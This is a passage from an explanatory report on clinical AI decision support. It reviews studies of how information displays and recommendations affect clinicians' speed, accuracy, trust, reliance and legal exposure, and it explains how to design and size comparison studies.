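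The trauma experiment timed first and final answers, so it did not count the time clinicians spent reading a recommendation if they then kept their answer. Everett and colleagues timed whole cases. Physicians who got the AI's opinion first were 57 seconds faster than those who got it second, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). It grew to 92 seconds after the researchers removed six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the second-opinion group, and removing people from only one group can bias a comparison.

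Clinicians' impressions of speed are not a reliable substitute for measured time. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in total time between radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and those who gave their own answer first. But when asked whether the AI had made them faster, the first group gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 and the second gave 2.5.

#### Lay people under time pressure

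In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), lay people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules on the screen. In the second experiment, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes, some with countdown timers and some without. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

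| | Time per puzzle | Score | Followed wrong or inferior advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI first | 76 seconds | 0.77 | 41% |
| No timer, AI after a first answer | 79 seconds | 0.79 | 36% |
| Timer, AI first | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| Timer, AI after a first answer | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |

Without timers, whether people saw the AI's advice first or later made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and scored about the same, but they followed bad advice more often. People with timers but no AI took 44 seconds and scored only 0.51, where the best medicine earns one point and an inferior one earns half a point.

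Part of the 14-second gap may come from the time limits, which allowed everyone 60 seconds per puzzle and gave people who answered before seeing the AI's advice another 20 seconds to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that the people most prone to follow bad advice did better on hard puzzles under time pressure when they had to answer first (70% compared with 55%).

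#### Reading scans with and without AI

Most measurements of clinicians' speed come from radiology and compare work with and without AI. In one study covered by *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening, AI cut the median reading time from 160 to 86 seconds. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI cut the median reading time from six seconds to three without a significant change in accuracy. Results for prostate scans vary more. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* describes one study in which reading time fell from 170 to 66 seconds and another in which it rose from about four minutes to more than four and a half.

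AI probably saves the most time when it takes over a search. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, AI cut reading time from 38 to 30 seconds when radiologists had to list every liver lesion, but only from 18 to 17 seconds when they had to report just the suspicious ones.

Faster reading can also mean more false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI made inexperienced readers about a minute faster and raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance.

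#### Information displays against recommendations

The trauma experiment appears to be the only study to have timed clinicians using both formats. It found no difference in speed, but it concerned treatment, and clinicians worked at the pace of the recordings. No study appears to have directly compared how quickly clinicians reach a diagnosis with an information display and with a recommendation.

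The closest evidence comes from the 32 pilots who had to choose another airport. After an engine failure, they decided 99 seconds faster with highlighted information and 85 seconds faster with recommendations than they did with a plain table. The difference between the two aids could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had expected pilots to decide more slowly with highlights than with recommendations, but they did not.

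When a passenger needed urgent medical help, pilots who had seen highlights during normal flight and then got a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than those who got only a recommendation (95% confidence interval −6 to 170). Many of the pilots who had seen highlights had already picked an airport in case of trouble, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation from scratch. A hospital could get a similar benefit by showing clinicians the ambulance crew's findings before the patient arrives.

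### The trade-off in emergencies

Radiology software can finish its analysis before anyone opens the scan, but software in a trauma room gets most facts at the same time as the team or later. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that early advice is based on less information and may be less accurate, but can stop a team from pursuing the wrong plan. Later advice may be more accurate but come after the team has made its decision, as about a third of the recommendations did in their experiment.

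A calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two. Suppose team leaders treating injured children like the girl in the earlier example would be right 55% of the time without advice. Suppose also that they follow the AI if they are still undecided and ignore it if they have already decided.

| When the advice appears | AI is right | Leaders still undecided | Extra correct decisions per 100 |
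|---|---|---|---|
| After the ambulance report | 65% | 90 in 100 | 9 |
| After the first vital signs in hospital | 75% | 60 in 100 | 12 |
| After the full examination | 80% | 30 in 100 | 7.5 |

The last column multiplies the number of undecided leaders by the AI's advantage over them, so the first row is 90 × (65% − 55%). In this example, it is best to show the recommendation at the middle moment, even though the AI is more accurate later. If leaders decided more slowly, waiting for the full examination could be better. A hospital can estimate both columns from recorded cases before choosing when a recommendation should appear.

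An information display avoids part of this trade-off because it can show a falling blood pressure as soon as someone measures it, without waiting for enough information to support a recommendation.

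## Trust: what clinicians and patients report, and what clinicians do

Asking clinicians which format they trust most can mislead a hospital that is choosing between formats, because clinicians sometimes follow advice that they rate poorly. Hospitals may be tempted to rely on the answers anyway, since a questionnaire about trust is much cheaper than a study of accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also warns that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

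### Less trust but more agreement in the strep throat experiment

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues asked 121 US clinicians to diagnose eight patients with sore throats from a short description and a photograph of the throat. The clinicians said whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection, and chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a test.

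The experiment compared a risk score with a recommendation. For the first four patients, the screen showed the Modified Centor Score, a familiar rule that estimates the probability of strep from the patient's age and four signs and symptoms. For the other four, it showed a simulated AI's answer, "positive" or "negative", with one of three additions: the AI's accuracy figures, a chart of the features that most influenced the answer, or photographs of similar and contrasting cases.

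| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature chart | AI with example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Agreement with the output | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians trusted the first two AI formats significantly less than the Centor score, but agreed with all three far more. Gomez and colleagues conclude that advice can influence clinicians who do not consciously trust it.

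Much of the gap in agreement comes from how the researchers counted agreement. The Centor score gave a probability of 11–17% for patients who had strep and 5–10% for those who did not. A clinician who saw 15% and answered "negative" counted as disagreeing with the score, although "negative" is a sensible reading of a 15% chance. Clinicians recognised 10% of the strep cases with the score and about 60% with the AI. Someone who answered "negative" every time would have agreed with the score in half the cases, more than the clinicians did.

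The experiment therefore supports the claim that a clear answer changes more diagnoses than a low probability does. There is less support for the claim that clinicians follow AI output they distrust, because all the trust ratings were above the middle of the scale. The experiment also couldn't test over-reliance, because the AI was right every time.

Test requests matched the trust ratings more closely. With the two less trusted AI formats, clinicians sent significantly more of the patients without strep for a test. A clinician can accept the AI's diagnosis as the best guess and still want a laboratory to confirm it. A telehealth service that measured only agreement with the AI would miss these extra tests, which require trips its patients hoped to avoid.

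### The same advice with two labels

A cleaner test of whether ratings predict behaviour is to keep the advice the same and change only what clinicians think of it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

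Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. They lowered their ratings roughly twice as much when the advice was wrong. The label had no detectable effect on the other physicians' ratings.

The label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnostic accuracy, although a modest effect cannot be ruled out. Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. Harder cases cannot explain the gap, because the researchers randomised which X-rays came with wrong advice. But every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice.

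Doctors' accuracy was poor when the advice was wrong, whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. This is evidence against the idea that AI advice has special authority over doctors.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, while another 28% got both right. They suggest that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but the figures barely support that because each radiologist saw only two such cases. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, we would expect about 25% in each group.

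### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust ratings and overall agreement rates cannot measure this. In a hypothetical example, clinicians try two recommendation screens on 100 cases each. With each screen, the AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, and the clinicians follow its advice in 70. They rate their trust in both screens at 5 out of 7.

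| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Screen A: followed | 66 | 4 |
| Screen A: not followed | 14 | 16 |
| Screen B: followed | 56 | 14 |
| Screen B: not followed | 24 | 6 |

With screen A, clinicians rely appropriately in 82 cases (66 + 16) and follow wrong advice in only four. With screen B, they follow seven in ten recommendations whether or not the AI is right, so they rely appropriately in 62 cases and follow wrong advice in 14. The two screens would get equal ratings in a survey, but screen B leads to more than three times as many over-reliance errors.

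For yes-or-no decisions, appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy. When there are many possible diagnoses, a clinician can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

Some published tables on trust do not record what clinicians did. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted physicians as trusting an AI's output if they ranked it first for reliance, and as not trusting it if they ranked it second or third. A physician might well have followed the output they ranked second if it had been the only one available.

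### Can clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. It concluded that clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten relevant studies.

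The review also found some signs that clinicians could tell right advice from wrong. They agreed with wrong advice less often, and several studies found that they were less confident after wrong advice. The difference in agreement is weak evidence, however. A competent clinician who never looked at the AI's advice would also agree with it more often when it was right, because both had reached the correct answer.

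In ten of 11 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians' attitudes towards AI predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. This can be consistent with the strep throat experiment, because the review mostly concerns differences between clinicians and the experiment tested different formats. A sceptical doctor may follow AI less than an enthusiastic colleague, and both may still follow a simple "positive" more often than a familiar score they prefer.

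Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Without all three, researchers cannot tell whether a format failed because clinicians distrusted the AI, ignored it or followed it at the wrong times. Only two studies took place in real clinical settings, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the AI.

#### Asking clinicians to judge the AI

One possible remedy is to make clinicians consider whether the AI is likely to be right in each case. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 patient histories and listed up to three diagnoses for each, with three minutes per case. Every history came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in half the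 cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

| Physician's judgement | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians said "yes" 151 times out of 200, when the correct number was 100. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have got by always saying "yes".

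The question did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who did not. With so few physicians, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about four percentage points to a loss of about 13.

Physicians got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time when they judged the AI's list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. A physician who has already worked out the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list, so this difference does not show that judging the AI leads to better diagnoses.

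Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the physicians had nothing to help them recognise when they were trusting the AI too much. In an earlier experiment, people controlling simulated drones did better when the system warned them about this.

### What clinicians read and what they discard

A clinician can rate an AI highly after reading very little of what it wrote. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use a language model to make treatment decisions for two seriously ill transplant patients. The clinicians used it to look up facts, such as a dose or a drug's side effects, in 86% of encounters. They gave it detailed information about the patient in 82% of encounters, but only scanned its reply in 70%.

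One clinician said they were looking only "for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". A clinician who reads this way could come to trust a model because it keeps confirming their plans, and could miss the sentence that gives a reason to change them.

Clinicians read the model's reply more critically when the researchers had them write a note to a specialist and give it to the model. They checked whether the reply identified the patient's main problem, and one objected to the order of its steps. These five clinicians were not among the first seven, so the difference may partly reflect who they were.

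The same five compared 14 ways of displaying the AI's reasoning. They preferred tables, cards, scores and graphs that let them see every factor at once, and disliked having to zoom in or open hidden layers. They also rejected percentages, and one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence."

Their favourite design nevertheless gave each antibiotic a numerical score, such as 99 for linezolid. A score of 99 is no easier to interpret than a confidence of 63%, but it shows which drug the AI ranks first. The clinicians probably objected to output that left the choice open, like the emergency physician who disliked seeing "medium risk".

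Rahdari and colleagues recorded what clinicians did and liked, but not whether any design improved their decisions. Clinicians might make better use of a screen that slows them down, even if they like it less.

### What patients think of the two formats

Patients rarely see the software, but they may hear that their doctor used it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which members of the German public imagined being patients at four eye consultations. In one version, the doctor worked without AI. In another, "descriptive" AI highlighted features in images of the patient's retina (an information display). In a third, "diagnostic" AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis (a recommendation).

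The first experiment had 489 participants. The second had 570 and also varied when doctors saw the AI's output. Some looked at it together with the images, while others gave their own assessment first. The table shows average trust in the doctor's decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the doctor used AI | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Descriptive AI, together with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
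| Diagnostic AI, together with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Descriptive AI, after the doctor's own assessment | – | 5.54 |
| Diagnostic AI, after the doctor's own assessment | – | 5.35 |

When the doctor looked at everything together, people trusted decisions made with diagnostic AI less than those made with descriptive AI, by 0.37 points in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. When the doctor gave an assessment first, the gap was 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. This was a reduction of about 0.46 points (p = 0.007; 95% confidence interval roughly 0.13 to 0.79, calculated from the published standard error).

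In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would bias the doctor. One said the AI's finding was reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A hospital might therefore get little benefit from having the doctor assess the case before the AI does if the doctor does so silently.

The format had less effect on what people intended to do. In the first experiment, their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between conditions. In the second, willingness was 5.38 with diagnostic AI and 5.89 with descriptive AI when the doctor looked at everything together. Every imagined patient had a worrying result that needed action, which may have kept willingness high in all versions.

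The participants were about 25 years old on average, and most were part-time students with jobs, so older eye patients might respond differently. Schaffernak and colleagues also did not tell the participants whether the AI had agreed with the doctor.

Disagreement between a clinician and an AI can make patients less likely to follow the clinician's advice. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a 2025 experiment on lung scans, people chose between another scan in six months and immediate further tests. Only 48% followed the radiologist's recommendation when the radiologist's assessment was less serious than the AI's, compared with 63% to 65% when the two agreed, when the radiologist's assessment was more serious or when no AI was used.

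### Legal risk when a clinician overrules the AI

Like the trauma clinicians who feared a record of having overruled the AI, 21 of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) worried about their legal position when they overrode a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Physicians also fear being blamed for following an AI. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the doctor would still be at fault.

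Evidence about how courts might rule comes from mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

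When the AI had missed the bleeding too, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers varied how the radiologist worked but kept the mistake the same. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty after reading the scan once, with the AI's warning already on it. When the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the warning, 53% thought so.

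#### When overruling the AI also means departing from standard care

In these brain-scan cases, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, designed a broader test involving treatment decisions. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test with a case of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants rated the reasonableness of the physician's decision from 1 to 7.

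| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought rejecting the AI's advice was less reasonable than accepting it when the AI recommended the standard dose. But a physician who rejected that advice also departed from standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting its advice meant giving the standard dose, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting were similar.

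Tacconelli and colleagues call those similar ratings statistically equivalent, but they allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. For US adults, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting the standard dose. The 95% confidence interval for US adults reaches only 0.41 points in favour of accepting the AI's advice, so it excludes a 0.71-point penalty for rejecting the unusual dose. For German physicians, the interval reaches 0.75 points, so a penalty of that size remains possible.

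The legal fears therefore have some basis, especially when the AI finds something the clinician misses or when overruling it means departing from standard care. These fears could also affect decisions before any lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the brain-scan researchers, told Penn State that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI gives radiologists a reason to go along with it. This leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

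None of these experiments asked jurors about an information display. A display makes no recommendation for the radiologist to overrule, so it may leave less of a record of disagreement. But if a display had highlighted the bleeding in red, a lawyer could still ask why the radiologist had ignored it.

Having clinicians record their own assessment before they see the AI's output seems to reassure both patients and mock jurors. That is a reason to consider the practice, but it doesn't show that diagnoses become more accurate. In the trial that compared the two orders using a language model, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who gave their own assessment first.

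## How to run or judge a comparison of the two formats

Few researchers have compared information displays with recommendations directly, so a hospital may have to run its own comparison or rely on a study that only partly applies. How much anyone can learn from such a study depends on a few design choices, and a reader can check most of them in the published paper.

### Choose the decision and the reference answer

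Researchers should start by choosing one decision, such as whether a breathless patient has heart failure, and settling which answer counts as correct. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) treats an identifiable correct answer as essential for any experiment that ranks aids by how well people decide with them. Researchers who settle the answer after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one format. The original doctors' decisions are a weak standard of correctness, as they were for neurosurgery in the trauma experiment.

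Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Before recruiting anyone, they had five sepsis experts score every possible treatment for each case. Then 228 critical care physicians each chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for up to six complex cases.

A reader should check who set the reference answers, when they set them, and how the study handled cases on which the experts disagreed. Dropping those cases makes the reference answers more reliable, but it removes some of the patients for whom clinicians most need help.

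### Change one element at a time

An arm is one of the conditions a study compares. With four arms, researchers can add one element at a time, as in this example for the breathless woman.

| Arm | What the screen adds | What a difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing beyond the ordinary record | – |
| Information display | Her findings in order, with the 4 kg weight gain highlighted | The effect of organising the facts |
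| Information and risk score | "Probability of heart failure: 70%" | The effect of the probability |
| Information, risk score and recommendation | "Diagnose heart failure" | The effect of the advice |

If clinicians see two elements together, as they did with the risk score and recommendation in the trauma experiment, nobody can tell which one worked. Screenshots of every arm are the best way to check for this. If the paper has none, readers should be wary of labels such as "AI support".

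A hospital that can run only two study arms should compare the two screens it is choosing between. It will learn which one works better for its clinicians, but it may not learn why.

### Rotate the cases

If each clinician stays in one arm, every arm can use the same cases. If clinicians move between arms, each clinician needs different cases in each arm, because they would remember a case they had already judged. Researchers then have to rotate the cases across clinicians so that each case appears equally often in every arm. Otherwise one arm can score better because its cases were easier to diagnose.

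The order of the conditions also needs to be rotated. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutors' responses, each condition came first, second, third and last equally often. The clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) all diagnosed three cases without AI and then six with it, so practice or fatigue could explain any change between the two stages. This problem does not affect the main comparison, between two ways of showing the AI's predictions, because the researchers randomised clinicians between them.

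A study can rotate the order of the arms without rotating which cases appear in each arm, and a paper may report only that the order was rotated. A large gap between the raw and adjusted results suggests that the cases were uneven across the arms.

### Give the AI realistic mistakes

The AI's error rate in the study should match the real system's rate for the same kind of patient, because an AI that is never wrong makes recommendations look safe, while too many errors make them look useless. The rate for those patients may differ from the system's overall rate. Sivaraman and colleagues first checked their AI against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases.

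The best source of realistic mistakes is the real system's output. Researchers simulated the AI in 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Simulation lets them assign mistakes to cases at random, which better isolates the effect of wrong advice. But real mistakes are not random, so the overall result may not match what happens in a hospital.

When the mistakes appear also matters. *AI Knows Best?* made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that people would not lose confidence in it. Some products may behave this way, but it could also encourage over-reliance. A reader should check how many mistakes there were, how the researchers chose them and when they appeared.

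### Fix the timing and record every answer

Researchers need to decide when the output appears and make sure clinicians see it before moving on. If many clinicians finish a case before the output appears, the arms will look alike however good the advice is. Excluding those clinicians could bias the comparison, because people who finish early may be more confident or have easier cases. Researchers should keep them in the main analysis and report how many there were.

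The software should record each clinician's first and final answers, with the time of each. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell a corrected mistake from a case the clinician had right all along. But requiring a first answer can change how people think, so researchers should require it in every arm or in none. They can also log answers as clinicians choose and change them, as Mastrianni and colleagues did.

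Recording only whether the clinician accepted or rejected the advice can hide useful effects. When the AI's recommendation was poor, the sepsis physicians chose a treatment one step away from it in 39% of decisions, compared with 26% without AI (p = 0.09). These nearby treatments were much more often among the best options than treatments further away were.

### Separate right advice from wrong advice

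Researchers should score every arm, including those that never showed the AI's answer, separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. A hospital needs both accuracy figures to use the break-even rule. Only 13 of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues split their results by whether the AI was correct.

Reporting how the AI would have done alone also helps. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a simple baseline, the better result of always following the AI or always following the human. Sivaraman and colleagues' results show why this is useful. Their study compared one recommended treatment with two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

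| What physicians saw | Chose a best option | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than the AI alone would have, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). So less directive advice did not protect physicians from a weak AI. Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation made physicians reassess the patient, much as Mastrianni and colleagues suggest for trauma, though only seven participants described this in their comments. The experiment concerned treatment and had no information display.

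A paper's interval and p-value can seem to contradict each other, as in the comparison between one recommendation and no AI. The odds ratio was 1.69, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.58, which excludes 1, but the p-value of 0.077 was not significant. The researchers probably corrected the p-value for multiple comparisons but did not widen the interval. The corrected p-value is the safer guide.

### Work out how many clinicians to recruit

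Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 56.3% to 64.4%, the difference between the two AI formats in the trauma experiment. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

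Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 0.563 and 0.644. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the accepted risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The term in square brackets is the amount of chance variation in right-or-wrong results. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.475 ÷ 0.00656, or about 568 decisions per arm.

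That number assumes independent decisions. In practice, some clinicians are better than others, so 24 decisions by one person tell researchers less than 24 decisions by different people. The within-clinician correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain how to allow for it by multiplying the sample by a "design effect":

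1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × correlation

If each clinician makes 24 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same clinician is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.05, or 2.15. Each arm needs about 1,220 decisions, or 51 clinicians per arm if each works in only one. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the plan | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
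| Correlation of 0.01 | 30 |
| Correlation of 0.10 | 79 |
| 48 decisions per clinician instead of 24 | 40 |
| Real gain of 4 points instead of 8.1 | 214 |
| Three comparisons, with a stricter significance level for each | 68 |

According to Naqvi and colleagues, correlations within clinical sites and teaching programmes typically range from 0.01 to 0.10. They also warn against planning a study around a published effect, because small studies tend to reach significance when they overestimate the effect. Researchers should instead plan around the smallest gain that would change their choice of format.

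Even 51 clinicians per arm may be too few to measure over-reliance. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of decisions, each arm has 306 decisions with wrong advice. With the same correlation and accuracy near 50% on those decisions, the study would have 80% power only for differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

A study needs fewer clinicians if each one works in both arms. If they make 12 decisions in each arm, and the differences between clinicians stay the same throughout, Rutterford and colleagues' crossover formula gives a total of about 45 clinicians instead of 102. But what clinicians learn in one arm may affect their answers in the other.

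None of these figures accounts for repeated use of the same cases. Adding clinicians to a 12-case study gives a more precise result for those 12 patients, but little more evidence about other patients. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* covers planning for studies in which several clinicians read the same cases. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of scan-reading studies, found that none had published the data needed to account fully for repeated readers and cases, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The same is true of a paper that reports hundreds of decisions but treats them all as independent.

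### Test whether two formats are equivalent

A hospital might prefer an information display for reasons other than accuracy if clinicians are about as accurate with it as with a recommendation. A non-significant difference in accuracy can't establish that they are. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports on equivalence from the 1990s, 59 of which claimed equivalence on the basis of a non-significant difference.

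To test equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, and register it before collecting data. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the formats. With a margin of five points either way, an interval from −2 to +3 shows equivalence, while an interval from −2 to +8 is inconclusive. The trauma experiment's comparison of the two AI formats was also inconclusive.

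*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* uses a 90% interval, which matches two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Some regulators want a 95% interval, according to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025).

If both formats have the same true accuracy p and the margin is d, Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* give the number of decisions per arm as

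n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, and the 1.28 comes from 80% power, with the 20% risk of failure split between the two ends of the margin. For an accuracy of 60% and a margin of five points, n is about 1,640. Multiplying by 2.15 brings the requirement to 148 clinicians per arm, nearly three times as many as for the test for a difference.

Rutterford and colleagues and Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives 107 clinicians. With 107, a study of two equally accurate formats would demonstrate equivalence only about 60% of the time. But 107 is enough for a non-inferiority test, which determines only whether the display is no more than five points worse, and that may be all the hospital needs to know.

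The formats may also differ slightly in accuracy. If the true accuracies were 60% and 62%, the equivalence test would need 293 clinicians per arm under Penn State's formula.

#### Choosing an honest margin

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show but nearly meaningless. Axelsson describes a common rule that the margin should be at most half the lowest plausible benefit of the established option. Suppose earlier trials found that recommendations improved accuracy over no AI by 4 to 12 points. Under this rule, the margin would be at most 2 points, and the study would need more than 900 clinicians per arm. Few hospitals could run a study that large, so most may have to accept an uncertain answer.

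Careless delivery can also make the two formats look equivalent. If clinicians ignore both screens, or the recommendation arrives after they have decided, accuracy will be similar for reasons unrelated to the formats. A claim of equivalence is therefore credible only if the paper shows that clinicians saw and used the display or recommendation they were given.

### Choose between online cases, simulation and a trial in care

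Online cases suit early comparisons because researchers can control the AI's mistakes and give many clinicians the same patients. However, online cases can't show whether anyone would look at the screen in a crowded room. A simulation with a team, a mannequin and a clock can show this, but clinicians have to be in the hospital to take part, which makes recruitment harder and more expensive.

Only a trial in clinical practice can show what happens to patients. Kappen and colleagues suggest first using the model's accuracy, clinicians' likely decisions and the effect of treatment to estimate the possible benefit. A large trial is hard to justify if this estimate shows no likely benefit, or if a smaller study finds that clinicians' decisions don't change.

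#### Randomise clinicians or sites

If a trial randomises patients instead of doctors, doctors can apply what they learn from the AI to patients in the comparison group, as may have happened in the California trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports this kind of learning among clinicians using software that rates parts of a visit green, yellow or red. The share of visits that started with a red rating fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the software, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it.

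Kappen and colleagues therefore recommend randomising clinicians or hospitals. Randomising hospitals is better when staff work in teams and would pass on what they learn. But a trial with few hospitals can easily end up with groups that differ. Even in the Utrecht trial, which had 79 anaesthetists, outpatients made up 38% of one group and 27% of the other.

One remedy is to record every clinician's decisions before the trial starts. Another is a stepped-wedge trial, in which each site begins without the software and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. The software should also run in the comparison group with its output hidden from clinicians, so that researchers know what it would have advised.

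#### Allow for changes over time

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They propose trials in which some clinicians always have the software, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times.

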